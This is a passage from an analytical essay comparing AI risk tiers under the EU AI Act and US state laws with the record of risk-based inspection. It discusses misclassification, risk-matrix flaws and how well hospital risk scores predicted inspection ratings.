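# Misclassification in AI risk tiers, judged by the record of risk-based inspection

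## What are AI risk tiers, and how does risk-based inspection work?

An AI risk tier is a category that determines how many regulatory duties apply to an AI system or model, or how much attention it receives. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most elaborate set of tiers. Several US states have passed narrower laws for the developers of the largest models, and AI companies have their own scales. Sorting hazards this way is older than AI. In risk-based inspection, regulators of food, pollution, workplaces and banks estimate the risk that each site or firm poses and use the estimate to decide whom to inspect and how often.

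AI risk tiers and risk-based inspection both depend on someone judging risk before any harm has happened. Inspectors eventually find out how good the judgement was, because they visit the sites and some of the sites fail. Hardly anyone has had the chance to find this out for AI tiers yet.

### The EU's categories

The AI Act deals mainly with AI systems, which are finished applications such as a program that screens job applicants. The model is the trained network inside the application, and one model can be used in thousands of applications. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. By that measure, the vast majority of AI applications present no particular risk, according to *Risk levels*, guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator. Legislators judged whole classes of use in advance, and a system generally takes the tier of its use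 without anyone computing its own probability of harm.

The top tier covers prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine of them, including social scoring, which rates people by their conduct or character. The next tier covers high-risk systems, whose use can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that sorts CVs for a recruiter. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) restate the two ways a system can enter this tier. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs a third-party check under EU safety law. Or its use may appear in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The provider, roughly the company that develops the system, makes the first decision about its tier,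 and Article 6(3) lets providers exempt some systems on the Annex III list, for instance those that perform only a narrow procedural task.

Systems below the high-risk tier face far fewer duties. A customer-service chatbot has to do little more than tell users that they are dealing with a machine. Spam filters and AI-powered games fall into the minimal tier, which BIPT, the Belgian telecoms regulator, describes as largely exempt from regulation.

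General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini have no single use that would place them in a risk tier. DIHK, the German chamber of industry and commerce, describes them as outside the risk levels, with separate duties for their providers. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, and assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks.

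| Category | Example | What follows from it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring | A ban | 2 February 2025; for apps that make non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk, listed use (Annex III) | CV-sorting software | Risk management, data checks, records, human oversight and more | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, regulated product (Annex I) | AI safety component in robot-assisted surgery | The same | 2 August 2028 |
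| Transparency duties only | Customer-service chatbot | Disclosure to users | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal | Spam filter | Almost nothing | No date of its own |
| General-purpose models (separate layer) | GPT, Gemini | Documentation; for the most advanced, control of systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |

### What the high-risk tier demands, and when

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) breaks Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which cover high-risk systems, into 87 requirements. Four raters sorted these by type. Only 27 dealt directly with a hazard peculiar to AI, such as biased training data or an operator's tendency to trust the machine too much. Another 40 required an organisational process, and 20 required a document. All 18 requirements in the article on risk management were in the process group. The provider must look for foreseeable hazards, but the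 article does not list them. The figure of 27 is less certain than the total, because the raters came from one institution and agreed least about this group. Even so, most of the requirements concern processes or documents, so when a dangerous system is placed in too low a tier, its provider mainly lacks an obligation to look for hazards and record the search.

Nobody has to meet those requirements yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late. The standards translate the Act's general language into requirements that engineers can test against. According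 to the European Parliament briefing, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

The high-risk tier has no enforcement record. No authority has fined a company under its duties or cleared one of breaching them. The record will grow slowly once it begins, because the amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

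Enforcement of other parts of the Act, including the bans, the transparency rules, the general-purpose rules and a general duty to support staff's AI literacy, began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, enforces the rules for the most advanced models. It can ask for information, ask for access to a model to test it, require a provider to reduce a risk, ask for a model's withdrawal, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, these powers are reserved for cases where technical talks with the provider are not enough.

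### American state laws and company levels

US states have applied their tiers to developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very large training runs exceed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it became law, describes duties that increase with a developer's size. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a short transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing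 more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each year, starting by January 2027, a state department must advise the legislature on whether to change the boundaries between tiers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same revenue figure for its main duties, which include reporting critical incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 starts at the same time but goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. California's legislators considered audits but dropped them from SB 53 to meet opponents' objections.

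SB 53 also writes into law a practice that companies had started on their own. Each large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and those thresholds may have several tiers. Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own scales. Generally, the company itself defines the tiers, tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and assigns the model a tier. It commits to stronger security or safeguards if the model reaches a given tier.

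### How a risk-based inspection regime runs

*Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) gives the fullest general account of risk-based inspection, drawing on regulators in Britain, Ireland, Portugal, Canada, Australia and elsewhere. The regimes it describes all differ, but they follow much the same sequence of steps.

A regulator first decides which outcomes it exists to prevent and how much failure it will tolerate. It then chooses indicators of inherent risk, which comes from the business itself, such as what a factory makes or how close it is to a river. It also chooses indicators of how well managers control that risk, usually including the firm's compliance history. It combines these into a risk score, loosely on the principle that risk equals probability times impact. Environmental regulators tend to use a formula, and in England and Ireland the firm often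 fills in the assessment itself. British food inspectors and most financial supervisors rely more on an official's judgement.

A factory's risk score depends a good deal on how its parts are weighted. England's Environment Agency gave the quality of management relatively little weight, while its Portuguese counterpart multiplied the management score by three to reward firms for improving. Suppose a regulator adds inherent risk and management scores, where higher numbers are worse, for two hypothetical factories. The first scores 6 for inherent risk and 2 for management, and the second scores 4 for each. With equal weights, they tie at 8. With the Portuguese multiplier, the first scores 6 + (3 × 2) = 12 and the second scores 4 + (3 × 4) = 16, so the second looks clearly more dangerous although neither factory has changed.

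Regulators then group the scores into bands. Many use three (high, medium and low), but the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, had fifteen categories. A band is easy to act on, but the score behind it may not show how unsure the assessor was, and it usually doesn't show whether the risk is expected to rise or fall. Canada's banking supervisor, however, required its staff to record which way they expected a bank's risk to move, and over what period.

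A site's band determines how often inspectors visit. In *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, an interview with The Regulatory Review, Julia Black gives the example of inspecting some premises every six months, some every year and others every two years, whereas a uniform regime would inspect them all annually. If our regulator puts sites scoring 15 or more in the six-monthly group and those scoring between 10 and 14 in the yearly one, the second factory is visited twice as often as the first. In practice, other work takes staff time away from planned visits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive was spending about 60% of its inspection resources on investigating accidents, according to Black and Baldwin.

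Suppose an inspector then visits the second factory, finds that it has replaced its managers and repaired its alarms, and cuts its management score from 4 to 2. The total falls to 10, the site moves down a band, and its next visit is a year away. If she had instead found that management and alarms had deteriorated at the first factory, that site would have moved up a band.

A visit can correct one site's score, but it is harder to tell whether the scoring method works. Regulators have tried two checks. The first is back-testing, in which the regulator looks back after a year or so to see whether the risks it foresaw at a firm materialised and whether the firm's controls coped. Some regulators found that their supervisors routinely overrated the quality of firms' controls, by about 30%, and one changed its weights to allow for the bias. The second is to inspect a few sites at random, whatever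 their score. The Hampton Review, a 2005 report to the British government that urged all regulators to adopt risk-based methods, recommended a small random element for this purpose. Without it, a regulator that visits mainly high scorers learns little about other sites. Black and Baldwin warn of "model myopia", in which officials keep relying on indicators drawn from past problems and miss new kinds. They add that random visits help only if the inspector is free to look beyond the usual checklist.

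### Why regulators adopted it

The most obvious reason for risk-based inspection is a shortage of staff. Regulators have more rules than they can enforce in every firm all the time, so they have always chosen where to look, and a scoring system makes that choice visible. Earlier choices were not always defensible. Black recalls a legal services regulator who examined the pattern of visits and found that staff spent most of the summer inspecting firms by the seaside.

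Regulators also had a less noble motive, which was to avoid blame. Some agencies told their staff that nobody could blame them if they followed the scoring method. This worked badly where senior managers would not accept in advance that low-priority firms would sometimes go wrong. Staff there began to protect themselves by acting on political risk instead of the scores.

The other main argument concerns the burden on regulated firms. A single rule for everyone is clear and easy to write, Black says, but it covers things that pose no real risk and misses things that do. Her example is a speed limit that stays the same whatever the road conditions. Matching the requirements to the risk should spare harmless firms and leave more effort for harmful ones. The EU relied on this reasoning for the AI Act. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that risk-based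 regulation is the right approach to AI but argues that important provisions of the Act do not follow it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, goes further and calls the demands on high-risk systems excessive. In her view, the Omnibus mostly gave Brussels more time.

Proportionality is persuasive, but it depends on correct sorting, and a regulator cannot decide where to spend its money from a correct ranking alone. Black and Baldwin illustrate the second point with two imaginary companies, Scatterco, which poses 90 units of risk, and Millco, which poses 80. Scatterco ranks first, but it is disorganised and spread over many sites, so £5,000 of enforcement reduces its risk only to 70. The same sum reduces the well-run Millco's risk to 20. A regulator that simply targets the highest score therefore removes 20 units of risk when it could have removed 60. Critics also complain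 that risk-based inspection treats some firms too lightly and leaves officials too much discretion. Black replies that scarce resources force regulators to set priorities anyway, which is fair, though it justifies having priorities more than it justifies any particular score.

### What the comparison can bear

In the same interview, Black distinguishes two meanings of "risk-based". Risk can shape the rules, by determining which activities they cover and how heavy the requirements are. It can also shape how enforcers spend their time. AI tiers do the first and inspection bands do the second. The two are worth comparing because they sort in such similar ways. In both, someone uses a few observable features, such as size, sector or declared purpose, to estimate danger, and gives less attention to whatever is rated low. Inspection regimes have done this for long enough, and at enough sites, for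 researchers to compare the estimates with what happened.

Regulators will have better evidence for some hazards than for others. Slips and trips at work are common enough for the Health and Safety Executive to see where they cluster and whether its policies coincide with a drop in their number. Rare disasters don't provide enough data for this, and Black and Baldwin point out that regulators often speak of "risk" when they face uncertainty and have no reliable probabilities. Several of the harms that most worry AI legislators also lack reliable probabilities.

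The larger difficulty is that inspectors can check a risk score by visiting the site, whereas an AI tier usually prescribes duties and no visits. If inspectors find a low-band site filthy, they know its score was wrong. The AI Office can inspect sites, and Illinois will have its yearly audits, but the EU's tiers do not set a timetable of visits as inspection bands do. A system in the minimal tier may have no file to inspect, so a mistake there is likely to surface only through a complaint, an investigation or an injury. Inspection records can show how often, and in which direction, people go wrong when they sort hazards by indicators, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate for the AI Act.

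## What counts as a misclassified hazard, and what can tiers lose in principle?

A system is misclassified when its tier doesn't match the danger it poses. Under-classification puts a serious hazard in too low a tier, where its provider has no duty to look for the danger. Over-classification puts a minor hazard in too high a tier, where the provider pays for tests and documents that protect hardly anyone. To detect either error, a regulator needs a measure of danger other than the tier, such as an inspector's findings or a count of people hurt. One accident is weak evidence of under-classification, because a system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring someone will occasionally do so, and its low rating may still have been right.

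### Rule, application and drift errors

An app that identifies wild mushrooms from photographs could mistake a death cap for an edible mushroom, and someone could die. Its provider would still be correct to put it in the minimal tier, because foraging is not among the eight areas in Annex III and the app is not a product that needs a third-party safety check. This is a rule error, because the definition puts a serious hazard too low even when the provider applies it properly.

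In an application error, the definition is sound but someone misapplies it to a particular case. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which is plainly a listed use. Its lawyer decides that the software only puts files in order, calls this a narrow procedural task and claims the exemption in Article 6(3).

A drift error starts with a correct tier. A university buys a low-tier program that suggests improvements to students' practice essays. Two years later the university is short of staff and starts using the program's scores to decide who passes the course. The software hasn't changed, but Annex III lists this new use under education, and nobody has reviewed the tier.

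Rule errors show up in records of harm, if someone collects those records from every tier, or in tests of systems in the low tiers. A second legal opinion would not expose the problem with the mushroom app, because any competent lawyer would also put it in the minimal tier. Application errors are easier to look for. A researcher can give the same description to several qualified people and compare their answers, or an auditor can check the provider's reasoning against what the software does. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which, and a group of lawyers can agree on a misreading. To find drift, someone has to check a system at least twice. An audit in the essay program's first year would have found nothing wrong, but comparing its declared purpose with the university's later use would have exposed the change.

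An injury or death alone doesn't show which kind of error occurred. An investigator who traces a death to a low-tier system still has to ask whether the rules assigned the system to that tier, whether the provider misread them, and whether the system's use has changed since the provider chose the tier.

### How many errors a fairly good sorting makes

Suppose a regulator has 10,000 AI systems to sort, of which 100 are hazardous. Its method puts 80% of the hazardous systems in the high tier, along with 10% of the harmless ones.

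| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High tier | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Low tier | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of hazardous systems placed in the high tier, is 80%. Specificity, the share of harmless systems kept out of it, is 90%. Both figures describe systems already known to be hazardous or harmless. An inspector knows only a system's tier, so the predictive values are more useful to her. The positive predictive value is the share of high-tier systems that are hazardous, or 80 ÷ 1,070, about 7.5%. The negative predictive value is the share of low-tier systems that are harmless, or 8,910 ÷ 8,930, about 99.8%.

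More than nine in ten systems in the high tier are therefore harmless, even though the method wrongly flagged only one harmless system in ten, because harmless systems outnumber hazardous ones by 99 to 1. The predictive values depend heavily on the base rate, which is the share of hazards in the whole population. If 1,000 of the 10,000 systems were hazardous, the same method would put 800 hazards and 900 harmless systems in the high tier and leave 200 hazards in the low tier. Its positive predictive value would rise to 47%.

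With the original numbers, a provider who complains that its high-tier system is harmless will usually be right. The tier is still useful, because an inspector is about 33 times as likely to find a hazard there as in the low tier. The regulator could catch more hazards by moving the boundary, but would also flag more harmless systems. A stricter rule that caught 95 of the 100 hazards but flagged 30% of the harmless systems would expand the high tier to 3,065 systems, burdening 1,980 more harmless ones to catch 15 more hazards. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether that is worthwhile. The original method sorts 89.9% of systems correctly, but putting every system in the low tier would sort 99% correctly without catching any hazards.

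An agency that inspects only the high tier can calculate its positive predictive value exactly but not its sensitivity, because it has never seen the 20 hazards in the low tier. If it visited low-tier systems at random, it would find a hazard on about one visit in 447, so finding rare failures this way takes a large sample.

The table also gives every hazard equal weight. A sensitivity of 80% is not reassuring if the 20 hazards that the method missed include the only system capable of killing thousands of people.

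### What a risk matrix can lose

Regulators and companies often account for severity with a risk matrix, a table with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, usually a colour from green to red. The American Petroleum Institute recommends matrices for deciding which equipment to inspect first, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel. Some AI developers include basic matrices in their safety frameworks, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. The EU's tiers use a list of uses, Annex III, rather than a matrix. But the drafters also had to reduce probability and severity to a few categories, so they could have made some of the same mistakes.

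In the best-known critique of risk matrices, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. One cause is range compression, in which very different risks receive the same rating. JPT gives the example of a matrix that labels any loss above $20 million "catastrophic". A $50 billion loss, roughly what BP suffered from the Macondo oil blowout, gets the same label as a loss of just over $20 million. California's definition of catastrophic risk also has no upper limit, so it covers both an incident that seriously injures 51 people and one that kills a million.

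Range compression only hides differences, but Cox also showed that a matrix can put hazards in the wrong order and, under some conditions, do worse than chance. An example of the type he used needs only four cells. Probability *p* and severity *s* each run from 0 to 1, risk is *p* × *s*, and both scales are cut at 0.5. Hazards below the cut on both scales are rated low, those above it on both are rated high, and the rest are rated medium. The example also assumes that worse harms are rarer, with *p* = 0.75 − *s*.

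| Severity *s* | Probability *p* | Risk *p* × *s* | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

The hazard with the low rating carries four times the risk of the rarest one, which has a medium rating. Every low-rated hazard on the line has a risk above 0.125, and every medium-rated hazard has a risk of 0.125 or less, so whenever the matrix separates two hazards, it puts them in the wrong order. If severities are evenly distributed, the matrix misorders four in nine random pairs and ties the other five. Someone who followed the matrix and tossed a coin to settle ties would order 28% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for someone who tossed a coin for every pair.

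The reversal happens because hazards of equal risk lie on a curve, along which *p* falls as *s* rises, while the cells have straight edges. A negative relationship between probability and severity does not always cause this reversal. With *p* = 1.25 − *s*, worse harms are again rarer, but the middle of the line now passes through the high cell, and the matrix correctly orders every pair that it separates. So Cox claims that matrices *can* be worse than useless when probability and severity move in opposite directions. Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018) reproduces a passage in which he says they could be very useful when the two rise together. But people tend to use a matrix when they lack the numbers they would need to work out which situation they are in.

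Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox that uses a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably count as frequent. The small leak is rated medium risk because its severity is negligible, and the large one is rated high. Yet the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, compared with ten pounds for the large one.

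It is less clear how often such reversals happen with real hazards. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, argue that we should expect a negative relationship between probability and severity in many fields, because managers have worked hardest to make the worst events rare. They tested this on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Probability and severity were negatively correlated (−0.81). Range compression was severe, with risks in the low category differing by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix put the low and medium risks in the right order. The researchers obtained a reversal only after adding four artificial data points, because the higher categories had too few real infections.

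Many organisations also number the bands, say from 1 to 5, and multiply the numbers. The numbers only give an order, like places in a race, so the product has no fixed meaning. Suppose a table has three bands each for probability and severity. One hazard is in the top band for probability and the bottom band for severity, and another is in the middle band for both. If 3 means worst, they score 3 × 1 = 3 and 2 × 2 = 4, so the second hazard ranks as worse. If 1 means worst, the scores are still 3 and 4, but a lower score is now more serious, so the first hazard ranks as worse. Both conventions are in use. Of the 30 oil-industry papers that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed, five used 1 for the worst band and the rest used the highest number.

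*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which an AI provider scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying its likelihood, its severity and how hard it is to observe or control. Krisper objects to a factor like the third in engineering scores, asking whether a hazard is any less severe because we can detect it. The factor has some basis, since early detection can prevent harm if someone has time to act. But it can also lower the score of a very severe hazard because of a monitoring system that may not work.

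The bands' verbal labels also cause errors. In one experiment that Wolters Kluwer cites, people took "very likely" to mean anything from 43% to 99%. Two careful assessors can therefore put the same hazard in different cells, an application error that the rule's wording makes more likely.

Cox also worked out three conditions a matrix must meet to avoid the worst reversals. The blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) sets them out. First, every hazard in a red cell must carry more risk than every hazard in a green one. Second, a small increase in probability and severity must not take a hazard straight from green to red. Third, equal risks must have the same colour as far as the grid allows. The first condition rules out a red cell sharing an edge with a green one. The curve of equal risk through the midpoint of that edge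 slopes, so part of the green cell lies above it and part of the red cell lies below it, which means some green hazards are worse than some red ones.

With three colours, the conditions permit only one pattern for a three-by-three table and only one for a four-by-four table. In both, the whole bottom row is green, and that row includes the most severe events on the scale if their probability is in the lowest band. A consistent matrix of this kind must therefore give improbable catastrophes the lowest rating. The military standard in the fuel example rates them medium.

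### Expected loss, worst case and the sum of small risks

Whether an improbable catastrophe belongs in the bottom tier depends on what "risk" means. Expected loss is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its cost. A system that causes €1 million of minor losses every year has an expected annual loss of €1 million. A system with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a €5 billion disaster has an expected annual loss of €500,000. The first system ranks higher by expected loss, but the second ranks higher by worst case, because its worst annual loss is 5,000 times as large.

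The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity but doesn't say which to assess first. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) examines several readings of "combination". Under expected loss, an extremely severe harm can be classed as minimal risk if it is improbable enough. A regulator could instead assess severity first and estimate probability only for systems that could do grave damage, or assess probability first and set rare harms aside before considering how bad they are. The paper shows that these two procedures select different systems as high-risk, so a provider could apply the Act's definition faithfully and still place its system in a different tier than its regulator would.

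Expected loss makes sense when losses are frequent and someone can compensate the victims. A company can budget for losses of €1 million a year but may not survive a €5 billion claim, which would leave the victims unpaid. Expected loss also depends on a probability that nobody can check for a rare event. If the true chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000, its expected loss is €5 million and the ranking changes. Ranking by worst case avoids that estimate, but people can imagine a terrible worst case for almost any system, so a regulator who used only this method would put almost every system in the top tier.

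Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a set of triplets, each containing a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A regulator can work out the expected loss or identify the worst case from the full set, but not from a tier alone. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, thinks the triplets still omit how much the decision-maker minds each outcome. In his earthquake example, the same forecast of costs can be a significant or insignificant risk, depending on the level of cost the decision-maker regards as normal.

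Wall is right that a tier contains a value judgement, but his model of preferences is a doubtful guide to catastrophe. It comes from research on how people actually choose, and it makes each extra unit of loss matter less than the one before. With the figures in his example, a loss 1,000 times larger counts as only about 126 times as bad. A legislature may reasonably want each extra unit of loss to matter more than the one before.

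Tiers also fail to capture the total risk from many systems. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standard on risk assessment, which says that one limit of matrices is that users cannot add risks up, so no number of low risks makes a medium one. If each of the 8,930 low-tier systems in the earlier example independently had a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one such accident in the year would be 59%, even though no single system would deserve a higher tier.

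Assuming that AI applications fail independently is optimistic, since thousands of them can run on one model. If a fault in that model makes them all fail together, the accidents happen at once, even if the average number per year stays the same. An assessor who looks at each application on its own would miss this, which is a good reason for the EU to regulate general-purpose models in a separate layer.

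### The case for coarse tiers

Defenders of matrices mostly appeal to convenience. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* guidance recommends them as a screening tool for deciding which problems to treat first. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) finds them effective for getting timely results from a workshop, but accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Convenience matters to a regulator with thousands of systems and few staff, but it doesn't show that matrices lead to good decisions. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for published studies in which matrices improved risk decisions and found none.

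Krisper would replace matrices with full calculation. Assessors would estimate a range for each quantity, simulate many combinations and compare the results with the losses they are willing to tolerate. This avoids the arithmetic errors and shows the uncertainty. Krisper admits that it doesn't help with a danger nobody thought to include, and it needs estimates that are hard to obtain for new technology. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* describes the same dilemma in choosing the number of categories. Extra categories separate risks more finely, but when data are scarce they can make assessors less accurate. According to the review, applying a matrix consistently and openly is more important than the number of categories.

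Better design can remove some of the faults. Vatanpour and colleagues report that drinking-water managers in Alberta assign numbers to frequency and consequence, multiply them, and use the product to place each risk in the matrix. That should prevent the worst reversals if the numbers are sound. Scales on which each band is ten times the last reduce range compression, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses such steps for likelihood. But people find these scales hard to read. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,699 people and found that matrices did not always beat a short written description. Labels that grew with the scale, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, helped, and making the cells bigger as the risk increased helped to a lesser degree. Even with the larger cells, users got only 11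 of 18 comparison questions right, according to the Winton Centre's leaflet on the research, *The Risk Matrix*. The participants were members of the public, and trained inspectors might do better.

The best argument for coarse tiers is that companies and courts can apply them. A company can read Annex III before it builds anything and form a reasonable idea of its duties. If a regulator disagrees, a judge can decide whether the software ranks job applicants. It would be far harder to decide whether the annual chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, and the side with more statisticians would have an advantage.

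A coarse tier also does less harm if someone assesses each system more closely afterwards. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to do this, and their risk assessment should show when a system in that tier is harmless. Because the assessment covers systems already placed in the high-risk tier, it can expose over-classification but not under-classification.

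## How well have risk scores predicted what inspectors found?

A regulator can test a risk score by comparing it with the results of later inspections. Researchers have done this for English hospitals and doctors' surgeries, and for restaurants in American cities. Others have used a partly random inspection programme to study how US workplace inspectors should choose their targets. The best-known hospital score hardly separated good hospitals from poor ones. Several other scores did better than chance, usually by a modest margin, but inspectors who relied on them would still have missed many of the worst sites.

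### How Intelligent Monitoring scored hospitals

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates more than 30,000 health and social care providers in England. In 2013 it introduced Intelligent Monitoring, which gave a single risk score to each NHS hospital trust, an organisation that runs one or more public hospitals. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. The CQC and the consultants McKinsey chose about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, whistle-blowers' reports and the share of staff who had a flu vaccination. On each indicator, a trust received 0 points for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. Its risk score was its total points divided by the highest possible total.

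A trust with 150 relevant indicators could receive up to 300 points. A score of 21 points, or 7%, was enough to put it in band 1, the riskiest of six. A score of 7 points, or 2.3%, put it in band 6, the safest. Seven of the 150 indicators could therefore move a trust from the riskiest band to the safest. All indicators had the same weight, so a poor record on flu vaccination counted as much as a poor record on deaths.

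The CQC said the tool would help it decide "when, where and what to inspect". But it had also promised to send large teams of specialists to every trust by July 2016, whatever its score. This allowed a proper test of the scores, because inspectors visited the supposedly safe trusts too. They rated each trust Outstanding, Good, Requires Improvement or Inadequate. Griffiths and colleagues took the first 103 inspections, which covered 55% of trusts, and matched each rating with the last score published before the visit, on average 77 days earlier.

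The study first estimated how much each extra percentage point of risk changed a trust's odds of a better rating. If the score predicted ratings, the odds ratios would be clearly below 1.

| Rating | Odds ratio per extra point of risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 0.38 | 0.14 to 1.05 |
| Good or better | 0.94 | 0.80 to 1.10 |
| Requires Improvement or better | 0.90 | 0.76 to 1.07 |

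All three intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with no relationship. The most impressive ratio depends on just two Outstanding trusts.

Griffiths and colleagues then tried an easier test, which the CQC and the National Audit Office had also used. They grouped bands 1 to 3 as high risk and bands 4 to 6 as low risk, and counted trusts that inspectors rated Requires Improvement or Inadequate as poor performers. By that measure, 39 of the 50 high-risk trusts (78%) and 43 of the 53 low-risk trusts (81%) were poor performers. The bands classified 49 of the 103 trusts correctly, while calling every trust high risk would have classified 82 correctly.

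The score was somewhat better at identifying the worst trusts. Inspectors rated 6 of the 27 trusts in band 1 as Inadequate (22%), compared with 7 of the 76 in the other bands (9%). Separating band 1 from the rest was the most favourable of several ways to divide the bands, and the difference was still only weakly significant (p = 0.08). More than half of the 13 Inadequate trusts were outside band 1.

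Griffiths and colleagues concluded that the tool cannot predict the outcome of inspections, which is a little stronger than their data support for the worst trusts. Each extra point on the risk score was associated with 11% higher odds of an Inadequate rating, with an interval from 6% lower to 32% higher. For two trusts six points apart, the riskier one's odds could be from a third lower to five times as high. The CQC may also have brought some inspections forward because of information outside the score, which could have made the tool look better or worse than it was. Still, the study did not support the CQC's plan to rely more on such tools as its budget shrank.

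### Would better weights have helped?

Equal weighting might have hidden a few useful indicators among many useless ones. Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, looked for better weights, using the first inspection of each of the 156 acute hospital trusts. Missing data reduced the sample to 120 trusts and 57 indicators. A regression with weights fitted to all 120 trusts matched 72% of the ratings. But some of the weights made no sense, because a worse result on the indicator raised the predicted rating.

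That is a sign of overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its data. To check for this, the researchers fitted the weights to the first half of the trusts inspected and used them to predict ratings in the second half. The model got 100% of ratings right in the first half and 24% in the second, about the rate expected by chance.

The model had to learn 57 weights from about 60 trusts, half of the 120, so it could fit almost any set of ratings. The two halves also differed, since inspectors gave most of the Good and Outstanding ratings in the second. The test shows that the CQC couldn't have learned reliable weights from its early inspections, but the indicators may still have contained some information. An AI regulator that wanted to learn weights from experience would have even less data, because nobody has yet inspected a system under the EU's high-risk duties.

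The CQC also lost information when it converted each indicator to 0, 1 or 2. Among the safety indicators, 94% of the entries were 0, although inspectors found much more variation in safety than that. A trust just below the threshold on every indicator would look free of risk, and therefore safer than a trust that crossed the threshold on one indicator but had excellent results on the rest.

A larger sample was available for general practices, the surgeries where patients see a family doctor. Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Using quality indicators to predict inspection ratings*, used 32 indicators for 5,988 practices. Their model predicted 79.7% of the ratings correctly. Inspectors rated 80.5% of these practices Good, so predicting Good for every practice would have been slightly more accurate. The model correctly predicted none of the 172 Inadequate ratings, and it predicted that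 140 of those practices would be Good.

The CQC retired Intelligent Monitoring after its fifth version and began developing a replacement called CQC Insight. The CQC had already replaced an earlier tool, the Quality and Risk Profiles, which used hundreds of weighted indicators. Critics found the profiles too complex, out of date and poor at predicting problems.

### Patients' reviews

Griffiths and Leaver (2017), in *Wisdom of patients*, tried a much simpler score for English hospitals and trusts. They averaged the star ratings that patients had left over the previous 90 days on Facebook and two health feedback sites. They also included tweets about the quality of care, using a model they had trained to find these tweets and rate each from one to five stars. They then compared the average on the first day of each of 456 inspections with the resulting inspection rating.

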